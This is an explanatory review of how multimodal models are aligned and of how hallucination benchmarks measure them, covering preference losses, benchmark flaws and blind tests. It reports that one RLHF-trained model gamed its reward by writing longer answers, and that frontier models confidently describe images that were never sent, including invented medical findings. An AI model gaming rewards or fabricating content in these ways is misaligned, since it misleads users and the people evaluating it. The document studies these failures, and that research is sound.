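# Aligning models that handle images, audio and text: preference data, benchmarks and training algorithms

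## What multimodal models are and what aligning them involves

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, audio or video as input as well as text. A user can give it a photograph and ask what it shows, or play it a recording and ask for a summary. Many answer only in text, while others also produce speech or pictures. Once a model can process these inputs, aligning it means training it further so that people prefer its answers and the answers fit what the user showed or played. The methods come largely from text-only language models. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues) surveys their use across all three fields.

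### How an image or a sound becomes input

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and predicts the next token from the vectors so far. An image must also reach the model as vectors, and the usual design has three parts. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical example, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family of open models. A vision encoder, a network already trained on many images, cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A projector, here a two-layer network, merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one vector of the length the language model expects. The language model then reads these merged vectors, called visual tokens, along with the tokens of the question and writes its answer.

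MOSS-VL, an open model from the OpenMOSS team, uses patches 16 pixels wide and the same four-into-one merging, according to the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026). It therefore turns a photograph of 1,024 by 768 pixels into 768 visual tokens, far more than the question that comes with it. Unlike the usual design, MOSS-VL keeps these tokens out of the text sequence. Twelve of its 48 layers access them through a mechanism called cross-attention, so the model can keep taking in new video frames while it answers.

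Models handle sound in a similar way. In the smaller versions of Gemma 4, Google DeepMind's open model family, an audio encoder processes the recording in 40-millisecond chunks and passes continuous vectors to the language model. The 12-billion-parameter version has no encoders. At 16,000 samples a second, each 40-millisecond chunk of sound is 640 numbers, which a projection maps directly into the language model's vector space (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). For images, this version replaces a 550-million-parameter encoder with a single matrix multiplication that has 35 million parameters.

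*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts designs by how early they combine different types of input. In late fusion, a thin projector connects a frozen, pretrained encoder to a language model. In mid-fusion, where the paper places Qwen3-VL, the encoder and the language model are trained together. Early fusion puts text, images and sound into one shared space from the first training step. The design determines which parts of the network can change during training on preferences or rewards, and with early fusion every update affects the whole model.

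### The stages of training

*Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides training into pre-training, instruction tuning and alignment with human preference. Pre-training mostly uses simple pairs, such as an image with its caption or speech with its transcript, to make the new vectors intelligible to the language model. The Qwen team first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text-reading data. They then trained the projector, encoder and language model together on roughly 2.1 trillion more tokens.

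Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to answer requests. Each example holds an image $I$, a question $x$ and a target answer $y$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, I, x).$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the target answer, $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to $y_t$. The loss is small when the model assigns the target answer a high probability. Qwen3-VL's instruction data contained about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only.

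This objective trains the model to imitate the target answers. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such an objective cannot fully measure whether an answer is preferred, safe or faithful to the evidence. The formula weights every token of the target equally, so a word that names the wrong object counts no more than one that merely changes the style. The model also never sees a bad answer marked as bad. Training on preferences addresses this by comparing better answers with worse ones.

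### Hallucination and the language prior

If a multimodal model is shown a photograph of green bananas and says they are yellow, it has hallucinated, meaning that its answer contains something the image does not support. The likely cause is the language prior, which is what a model would expect from the words of the question alone. Bananas in written text are mostly yellow, so a model trained on a lot of text can give that answer without using the picture. Had the bananas been ripe, the same shortcut would have produced a correct answer and nobody would have noticed. Hallucinations may also occur because an encoder loses small details or because the model mistakes a pear for a banana.

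Developers of current models still treat priors as a practical problem. The Qwen team found that instruction tuning had left Qwen3-VL with strong but wrong priors. They used a later training stage to correct them, with tasks chosen to trigger the errors, such as counting objects in counter-intuitive scenes and reading difficult clock faces. They also removed mathematics problems from one training set when a text-only model could solve them without the image.

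### From a preference pair to a loss

A preference pair in text-only training is a question with two answers, one chosen and one rejected. The multimodal version adds an image. Yu and colleagues write it as $(x, I, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the question, $I$ is the image, $y_w$ is the chosen (winning) answer and $y_l$ is the rejected (losing) answer. For the kitchen photograph, the question might be "What is on the counter?", the chosen answer "a bowl of green bananas" and the rejected answer "a bowl of ripe yellow bananas". Both answers are fluent, and without the image the rejected one may even seem more likely.

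To learn from such choices one needs a model of how they come about. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, I) = \sigma\big(r(x,I,y_w) - r(x,I,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

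The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so only the difference between them matters.

A reward model is a network trained to produce these scores. Developers usually start from a multimodal model, have it output a single number, and fit its parameters $\phi$ by minimising

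$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,I,y_w) - r_\phi(x,I,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the preference pairs. The loss falls as the reward model scores chosen answers further above rejected ones. Reinforcement learning can then train the answering model, called the policy, to earn high scores:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,I,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

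The average is over answers $y$ that the policy $\pi_\theta$ itself generates. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards odd answers that an imperfect reward model happens to score highly. When the scores come from human judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

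Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for text, does away with the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that solves the maximisation above has a known form: it takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for the score gives

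$$r(x,I,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x,I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,I)} + c(x,I).$$

The last term, $c$, comes from the rescaling and depends only on the question and the image. It is the same for both answers of a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains is a loss that uses only the probabilities of the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x,I)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x,I)}\right)\right].$$

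Each logarithm, called a log-ratio, is positive if the policy gives the answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives a lower one.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the log-ratio of the chosen answer is +2 and that of the rejected answer is −3. The policy then gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected answer about a twentieth. The margin, the number inside $\sigma$, is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The preference probability is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, about 0.47. The loss was 0.69 at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model were identical and both log-ratios were zero. So the policy has moved in the right direction, and training on this pair will keep moving it that way, a little more weakly than before.

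Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, even though the good answer would then be less probable than before. Because every term contains the same image, a model can also lower the loss by learning which wording is preferred, without using the image. Despite these weaknesses, DPO is simple to run because it needs neither a reward model nor new answers during training. Yu and colleagues note that training is slower because both the policy and the reference model must be loaded.

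### What the field lacked in 2025

When Yu and colleagues surveyed these methods in March 2025, they found the data scarce and narrow. They knew of no public multimodal dataset of more than 200,000 samples that was annotated entirely by people. Of the nineteen datasets in their overview, nine cover only hallucination, and people labeled only four. Mathematics, charts and reading text in images had too little coverage. Cost is a large part of the reason, because an annotator has to inspect the image as well as read two answers. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) still describes annotated pairs as expensive to collect and prone to inconsistency, and builds a reward model without human preference labels.

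Evaluation was similarly narrow. Most studies tested a new method on a few key areas, such as hallucination, conversation or safety. Gains in those areas don't show whether the training helped or harmed other abilities, such as reading charts. Methods are also hard to compare when they were evaluated on different tests.

The remaining gap concerns the image itself. Many methods built their pairs from differences in text and made little use of visual information. Yu and colleagues describe three ways in which researchers had tried to bring it in, all with drawbacks:

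- Pair the good answer with a damaged or irrelevant image and treat the combination as the negative example. There is no robust measure of how good such an image is, and making it can take a lot of computing.
- Let the model answer from a damaged image, then use that answer as the rejected one for the original image. This adds variety, but the comparison is still between two texts.
- Score how well a text matches an image with a separate model such as CLIP, and use the score to filter data or as a reward. Any bias in the scoring model then passes into the training.

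### How common preference training is now

Yu and colleagues also wrote that most leading multimodal models skipped the preference stage and stopped after instruction tuning. The models they cite for this, including Qwen2-VL, Molmo and Pixtral, date mainly from 2024, and they note that the newer Qwen2.5-VL has a DPO phase. Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 are mixed and too few to estimate a proportion, but they show that several of the best-known open models now continue training after instruction tuning.

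The clearest change is in Qwen3-VL, whose training ends with reinforcement learning. One declared aim of that stage is "preference alignment", which means rewarding answers to open-ended questions for being helpful, factually accurate and suitable in style. Rules determine the reward where they can, and otherwise other Qwen models act as judges, grading each answer against a reference answer. The Qwen team describes no human-labelled preference pairs for this stage, so any human preferences would enter only indirectly, through the jud models' own training.

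Its sister model Qwen3-Omni, which also handles sound, follows the same pattern, according to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025): supervised tuning, then distillation (learning from a stronger model's outputs), then reinforcement learning with rewards from rules and judges. An and colleagues state that reinforcement learning did not change the Thinker, the part of the model that writes text, but the developers' report contradicts this and is the better authority. ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL relies more on people's judgements, combining RLHF with rewards from automatic verifiers, according to *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models*.

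Reinforcement learning after instruction tuning is not always preference training. A rule that rewards a correct final answer to a geometry problem doesn't indicate which of two correct answers a person would rather read. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) lists a reinforcement learning stage with its own reward system, aimed at least partly at longer reasoning. In *LoopVL* (2026), the final stage is visual reinforcement learning on 6 million tokens, compared with 16.81 billion in the supervised stage before it. The reinforcement learning stage alone is weak grounds for calling either model aligned with human preferences.

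Other developers still release models after supervised training only. *Molmo2* (2026) describes pre-training on images followed by two supervised stages, the second with longer inputs. The OpenMOSS team states that neither of MOSS-VL's two post-training stages uses reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether Gemma 4 belongs in this group. Google DeepMind describes its post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with a reasoning mode added, but does not describe a preference stage. To reduce hallucination, the company added training examples that encourage the model to hedge, to refuse, or to attribute its statements to the material it is given, and it reports that these improved the model's scores for factual accuracy without lowering its other scores.

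## Measuring invented content before and after training

Alignment papers that claim to reduce hallucination usually run some of the same six tests before and after training. POPE and HallusionBench ask yes/no questions about images. CHAIR and Object HalBench count the objects that a model's description mentions but the image doesn't contain. AMBER combines yes/no questions with checks of descriptions, and MMHal-Bench uses a language model to grade free-form answers. The same training can improve one score and worsen another, so it matters which ones a paper reports.

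### Yes/no questions

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which consists of questions like "Is there a car in the image?" with only the object changed. The usual version has 500 photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes in which annotators marked every object from 80 classes. Each photograph has three questions about objects it shows and three about objects it does not.

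POPE has three sets of 3,000 questions, which differ only in the absent objects they ask about. The random set uses any class that the annotators did not mark. The popular set uses the most common classes in the whole collection, and the adversarial set uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph, such as a fork when there is a dining table. Li, Du and colleagues included the last two sets because they had found that about half of the objects early models invented were among the ten most frequent in COCO. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses a larger version of POPE, with 27,000 questions over three image collections.

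Grading is easy, because a program only has to find "yes" or "no" in the answer. The main score, F1, combines precision $P$ (how many of the model's "yes" answers are right) with recall $R$ (how many of the objects that are present get a "yes"):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A model that answers "yes" to every question has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of about 66.7%. MultiModal-GPT, one of the 2023 models, did almost exactly this on the random set, with an F1 of 66.68% and an accuracy of 50.03%. A model can therefore reach an F1 in the high sixties without using the photographs.

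*HallusionBench* (2023) covers harder material, including charts, maps, posters and optical illusions. It has 1,129 handmade questions about 346 figures. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, explains that some figures are edited copies of others, so a claim can be true of one version and false of the other. Suppose a chart shows France ahead of Spain and its edited copy shows the reverse. A model that answers from memory will give the same answer for both and get one wrong. The benchmark's strictest score requires a correct answer for every version, so it partly tests whether the model uses the image.

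### Counting absent objects in a description

Yes/no tests reveal little about how a model behaves when it writes at length, according to Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*. The oldest measure for descriptions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined in two versions:

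$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{descriptions with an absent object}}{\text{all descriptions}}.$$

Suppose a model writes ten descriptions that mention 50 objects in total. Five of those objects are absent from the photographs, and they are spread over three descriptions. The rate of invented content is 5/50, or 10%, by object and 3/10, or 30%, by description. Papers often quote only one of the two figures.

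A program finds the objects by matching each word against a list of synonyms for the 80 COCO classes, so that "player" counts as a person and "hot dog" does not count as a dog. An object counts as present if it appears in either the COCO labels or the captions that people wrote for the photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because the labels include dining tables but not coffee tables, and caption writers leave many things out. The program ignores anything outside the 80 classes, whether or not it is in the photograph. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes an alternative, ALOHa, in which a language model extracts the objects without a fixed list.

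The 2018 study also has an early example of training that improved one score but made hallucination worse. The researchers compared two versions of a captioning model, one of them trained to maximise CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption resembles human-written ones. That version scored 117.2 on CIDEr, compared with 107.6 for the ordinary version, but 13.6% of its captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, up from 8.4%.

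CHAIR scores also depend on the wording of the request. Li, Du and colleagues asked the same models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". For mPLUG-Owl, the average length rose from 36 to 99 words and the rate by description from 25.4% to 76.8%. LLaVA's rate by object was slightly better than MultiModal-GPT's with one wording and slightly worse with the other. Recent papers use similar set-ups. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses 500 random photographs from COCO's 2014 validation set and allows up to 512 tokens. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the same limit, with a prompt to describe the image in detail.

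Object HalBench is CHAIR adapted to long descriptions. Yu, Yao and colleagues added eight differently worded prompts to make the results more stable, and they report a response rate (by description) and a mention rate (by object). The version described in *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) has 300 image-prompt pairs, and a GPT model picks out the objects before a program compares them with the COCO labels. That paper reports the response rate both over all descriptions and over only those that mention a COCO object. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) appears to use the name for another procedure, with 500 random photographs and a single prompt. Scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even under the same column heading.

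Object HalBench also leaves out most kinds of error. Yu, Yao and colleagues trained a model called Muffin on human corrections, and the share of its answers that the benchmark flagged for hallucination fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, slightly below GPT-4V's 13.6%. They then had people mark every hallucination, including wrong positions and numbers, in 146 answers drawn partly from the same benchmark. The share of answers with hallucinations fell only from 74.7% to 55.5% in this evaluation, and GPT-4V was clearly ahead at 45.9%. The two sets of questions differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the automatic test showed a much larger improvement than the human graders did.

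### Why coverage has to be reported too

If each of the ten descriptions is cut off after its third object, 30 mentions remain. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that invented objects tend to come in the middle and later parts of an answer, so we can assume that only one of the five invented objects survives the cut. The rate by object then drops from 10% to 3.3%, and the rate by description from 30% to 10%, although the model has not become any better at recognizing objects. If the photographs contain 90 annotated objects, the long descriptions correctly name 45 (half) and the short ones 29 (about a third).

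AMBER reports this share as a separate score, called Cover. Its 1,004 images have labels for 337 kinds of object, compared with 80 in COCO. The model first describes each image, and a program compares the nouns in the description with the labels. The model then answers 14,216 yes/no questions about objects, their attributes and whether two of them touch. AMBER uses no language model as a grader, which makes it cheap and repeatable, though the program makes mistakes, such as taking the colour orange for a fruit. All 4,924 questions about whether an object exists concern absent ones, so a model that always answered "no" would get every one of them right. AMBER therefore also reports accuracy over the whole set of questions.

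Results for two of the tested models show what Cover adds. Qwen-VL named an absent object in fewer of its descriptions than GPT-4V did (23.6% against 30.7%), but it also named fewer of the annotated objects (49.4% against 67.1%). A slightly larger share of the objects Qwen-VL named were absent from the image (5.5% against 4.6% for GPT-4V). When the researchers cut the models' descriptions off at different lengths, the longer versions had both higher coverage and more hallucination.

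Readers differ in how much they value coverage. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which some visually impaired people preferred captions that mention more, while others preferred captions that are correct. A single hallucination score cannot reflect that choice, and training a model to lower the score rewards it for leaving things out.

### Free answers and changing graders

MMHal-Bench comes from *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023). It has only 96 questions, which combine eight question types, such as counting, comparison and spatial relations, with twelve topics. Its designers chose questions that made one LLaVA model hallucinate, then found that other models failed on them too. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6, and a score below 3 usually counts as a hallucination.

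The score rewards informative answers as well as correct ones, so it can rise even if hallucination doesn't fall. In *MM-RLHF* (2025), preference training raised the average score of LLaVA-OneVision, a seven-billion-parameter model, from 3.22 to 4.08, but its hallucination rate stayed at 38.54% (37 of the 96 questions).

The original grader has no access to the image and compares the model's answer with a list of objects and an answer written by a person. Its judgments of hallucination matched people's in 94% of cases for two early models. But Yu, Yao and colleagues found it unreliable because the list is incomplete, and had people judge hallucinations instead. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues at Apple also found, in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), that the grader sometimes marked correct answers as hallucinations because they contained more detail than the reference.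 They kept the questions and replaced the grader with GPT-4o, which can process images.

Letting the grader see the images can reverse a conclusion. Amirloo and colleagues trained a LLaVA model with a variant of DPO that mixes stored preference pairs with fresh ones. The model's score fell from 2.95 to 2.83 with the text-only grader but rose from 2.75 to 3.10 with the grader that saw the images. Scores reported under the same benchmark name also differ between papers. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF scored 2.53 in the paper that introduced it, while *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) lists it at 2.02. A different version of GPT-4 could explain the gap, but neither figure is reported with enough detail to be sure.

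The Apple experiments also show that the same training can raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another. When the researchers trained the LLaVA model on about 5,700 human-corrected answers from RLHF-V, its MMHal-Bench score from the image-viewing grader rose from 2.75 to 3.26. But its POPE score fell from 86.4 to 83.9, and the share of COCO objects it named in a full description fell from 68.1% to 64.3%. Some of the MMHal-Bench gain may therefore have come from saying less. Training on another dataset, POVID, raised all three measures.

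| Test | Task | Usual size | Main scores | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Say whether an object is in the photograph | 500 images, three sets of 3,000 questions | F1, accuracy (higher is better) | Program |
| HallusionBench | Answer yes/no about original and edited figures | 346 figures, 1,129 questions | Accuracy (higher) | Comparison with known answers |
| CHAIR | Describe a photograph | 500 images | Rates of absent objects, by object and by description (lower) | Program with a synonym list |
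| Object HalBench | Describe a photograph in detail | 300 images, eight prompts | Same two rates (lower) | GPT model finds objects, program checks them |
| AMBER | Describe an image, then answer yes/no questions | 1,004 images, 14,216 questions | CHAIR (lower), Cover and F1 (higher) | Program |
| MMHal-Bench | Answer open questions | 96 questions | Score from 0 to 6 (higher), hallucination rate (lower) | GPT-4, GPT-4o or people |

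### Wrong labels, little headroom and old photographs

POPE treats the COCO labels as correct. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) checked them by having two people relabel all 500 photographs. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, a scooter was labelled as a motorcycle, and parsley on a plate as broccoli. The "no" answers were more reliable, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. Most of these problems arose because the original annotators had missed something small or half hidden.

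These errors are large compared with the differences between models. The 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested had F1 scores between 85.7% and 90.1% on the original labels. On the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first. The likely reason is that InternVL2.5-26B answers "yes" more readily. Where the original label was a mistaken "yes", those answers were scored as correct until the label was fixed.

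Even with corrected labels, POPE scores have little room to rise, because many of the models already answer more than 90% of the questions correctly for both present and absent objects. One of them, PaliGemma2-3B, said "yes" to only 10 of the 1,500 absent objects in the random set, so further improvement would be hard to detect. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding DASH-B, a test with a similar design but more difficult absent objects.

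Many of the remaining errors on POPE may come from wrong or ambiguous labels. In 2024, Amirloo and colleagues found that their models' POPE scores stayed between 86% and 88% while other scores improved. They checked 100 of the apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or disputable in up to 20. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that either answers after one look at the image or passes the question on. Under POPE's labels, 234 of its one-look answers are wrong. Under RePOPE's labels, 137 of those are correct, 41 are excluded as ambiguous and only 56 are still wrong. These were probably the system's more confident answers, so label errors may make up a smaller share of apparent errors elsewhere. That share should grow on any test as models improve and make fewer real mistakes.

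MMHal-Bench has the opposite problem. Models still have plenty of room to improve on it, but it has only 96 questions, so a measured hallucination rate of 38.5% has a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. When 12% of Object HalBench's 300 descriptions contain hallucinated objects, the margin is nearly four points. Many published gains are no larger than that, and few papers report a margin of error.

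A model tuned on the 2017 training part of COCO may well also have seen the photographs that CHAIR and POPE use, because COCO's maintainers redivided the 2014 collection that year and moved most of its validation photographs into the training part. Li, Du and colleagues point out that developers built most of the instruction data for early multimodal models from COCO. AMBER's designers tried to avoid this overlap by taking images from a free photo site and from COCO's test set, whose labels are not public. MMHal-Bench takes its images from the validation and test parts of another collection, OpenImages, and its questions are newly written.

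### Broader tests

In their 2025 survey, Yu and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate each alignment method on a much wider range of tasks than the usual few. The results in *MM-RLHF*, which shares some authors with the survey, support this. The LLaVA-OneVision model whose hallucination rate stayed at 38.54% improved its win rate from 15.2% to 37.2% on WildVision, which compares models' answers to users' questions about images. The hallucination rate alone would have suggested that the training had no effect.

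Training can also improve a model's conversation score without reducing invented content. In the experiments that introduced MMHal-Bench, ordinary RLHF raised a LLaVA model's conversation score from 86.3 to 93.4, but its MMHal-Bench score stayed at 1.8. The researchers found that the model had learned to earn higher rewards by giving longer answers.

WildVision began as an arena, a website where anyone can submit an image and a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Each vote is a preference between two models, so the Bradley–Terry formula or the similar Elo system from chess can turn the votes into a ranking. An arena's advantages over a fixed test are that people keep submitting new images and that scores have no ceiling, because models are compared with each other instead of an answer key. But voters may prefer a confident, well-written answer without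 checking every detail against the picture, so an arena is a poor substitute for a hallucination test. An experimental model can rarely get enough votes both before and after training, so the WildVision figures in *MM-RLHF* most likely come from WildVision's fixed set of questions, with a model as the judge.

MM-AlignBench is also meant to test alignment broadly. Yu and colleagues describe it as a manually annotated benchmark for how well multimodal models match human values. Shih, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, cover more types of input, with 130 text items and 50 each for audio, video and images. Three people and a judge model, Gemini-3-pro, graded the answers from 0 to 5. On images, the judge gave Gemini-2.5-flash an average of 3.94, Qwen-2.5-omni 2.32 and Phi-4 2.24. The people also rated Gemini-2.5-flash well above the other two, but the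 judge gave it higher scores than the people did on average for all four types of input. That is a reason for caution, since both are Gemini models.

So a broad test can still separate models from 2025, at least when they differ this much. POPE has little room left to show improvement, since 98% of SpecLook's one-look answers are right on the corrected labels. The evidence on CHAIR and Object HalBench is harder to interpret because papers from 2026 still run them on old models. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* trains LLaVA-1.5, and *Tell Models Where to Deviate* includes InstructBLIP and Shikra, all from 2023. These models hallucinate often enough for a new method to show a gain, but that isn't evidence that either test could rank the strongest models of late 2026.

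## Checking whether a benchmark needs the image

Some questions about an image can be answered without seeing it. "What is the capital of Nebraska?" requires only general knowledge, and "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" contains its own answer. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (Chen, Li et al., 2024) found both kinds of question in widely used benchmarks. A blind test measures how common such questions are. Researchers ask a model the questions without the images, then compare its accuracy with its accuracy when the images are included. If the two are close, a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence that the model can interpret images.

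### Running the test

The runs with and without the image should use the same questions, answer options, instructions and grading. Most models accept a question without an image. Chen and colleagues gave a plain grey picture to two that did not. The score without the image should be compared with the score from guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options and 50% on yes/no questions.

When a model refuses to answer questions, its score can understate how many it could guess correctly. On MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with images, the text-only model Qwen1.5-72B scored 21.4%, about the same as random choice. It scored 42.4% when Chen and colleagues put two worked examples in the prompt, which reduced refusals.

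A single blind attempt can also overstate how many tasks are answerable from the text, because the model may guess correctly. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, includes a blind test with three attempts at each task. The model passed 67 of the 522 tasks at least once, but only four on all three attempts. Many of the 67 had two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of or behind another boat.

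A further run can help to explain a high blind score. Most multimodal models start from a text-only language model, which can take the same test. If $S_v$ is the multimodal model's score with images, $S_{wv}$ its score without them and $S_t$ the score of the text-only model it started from, Chen and colleagues define

$$\text{gain} = S_v - S_{wv}, \qquad \text{leakage} = \max(0,\; S_{wv} - S_t).$$

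The gain is a model's score with images minus its score without them. The leakage is the score without images minus the score of the text-only model it was built from, and is meant to capture benchmark questions memorised during multimodal training. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% on MMMU with images and 43.6% without, a gain of 1.2 points. Its text-only starting model scored 25.7%, so the leakage was 17.9 points. But the starting model scored 35.1% when the prompt included two worked examples, so its refusals to answer probably explain about half of the apparent leakage.

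### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

A blind test can also examine what a model writes. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Phantom-0, a set of 200 open questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, circuit diagrams and newspapers. Every question refers to an image, but none comes with one. GPT-5 checks whether each answer mentions the missing image or expresses uncertainty. An answer that does neither counts as a mirage.

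All the frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions on average. When the researchers added a common evaluation instruction that tells the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. In one mirage, Gemini-3-Pro read out the number of a Texas licence plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

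In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose a non-existent image 200 times in each of five medical fields. It reported diseases, including melanoma and heart attacks, much more often than normal findings. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, so the experiment resembles a failed upload more than an ordinary question. The companies' chat apps produced fewer mirages than the models did when accessed directly, but that difference disappeared when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

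### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also ran blind tests on six benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models, 2.5-Pro and 3-Pro. Three were medical or biological: VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The others were MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. The prompts without images were the same as those with them, and most still told the model to answer from the image or video. The researchers summarise the results with a ratio:

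$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}.$$

A model that scores 60% without images and 80% with them has a mirage score of 0.75. The four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top of that range.

This ratio includes correct guesses. If $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing, a fairer version subtracts it from both scores:

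$$\frac{\text{accuracy without images} - c}{\text{accuracy with images} - c}.$$

With four options, $c$ is 25%, and the example becomes 35/55, or 0.64. Asadi and colleagues do not make this correction. The omission matters most for VQA-RAD, where they used 430 yes/no questions. A model that scored 80% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 0.63, even if the question text gave no clue to the answer. Differences in mirage score between benchmarks therefore partly reflect how many answers each question offers.

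The paper gives exact blind results for three of the models, so the correction can be applied to them. The table shows the corrected results for the four-option version of MMMU-Pro and for MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
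| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Without the images, all three models still do much better than guessing, so the main finding holds in a weaker form. The average of the six scores falls from 0.64 to 0.47. The same figures contradict another claim in the paper, that accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy the images added in every pairing. Gemini-3-Pro scored 37.9% without images on MedXpertQA-MM, and the images added 39.9 points. On MicroVQA it scored 32.1% without them, and they added 36.7 points. The claim could still be right if it rests on different runs, but the paper mentions none.

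### A text-only model on a chest X-ray test

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the images removed. On the private test set, it beat every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations of X-rays it had not seen, and these resembled the reference explanations.

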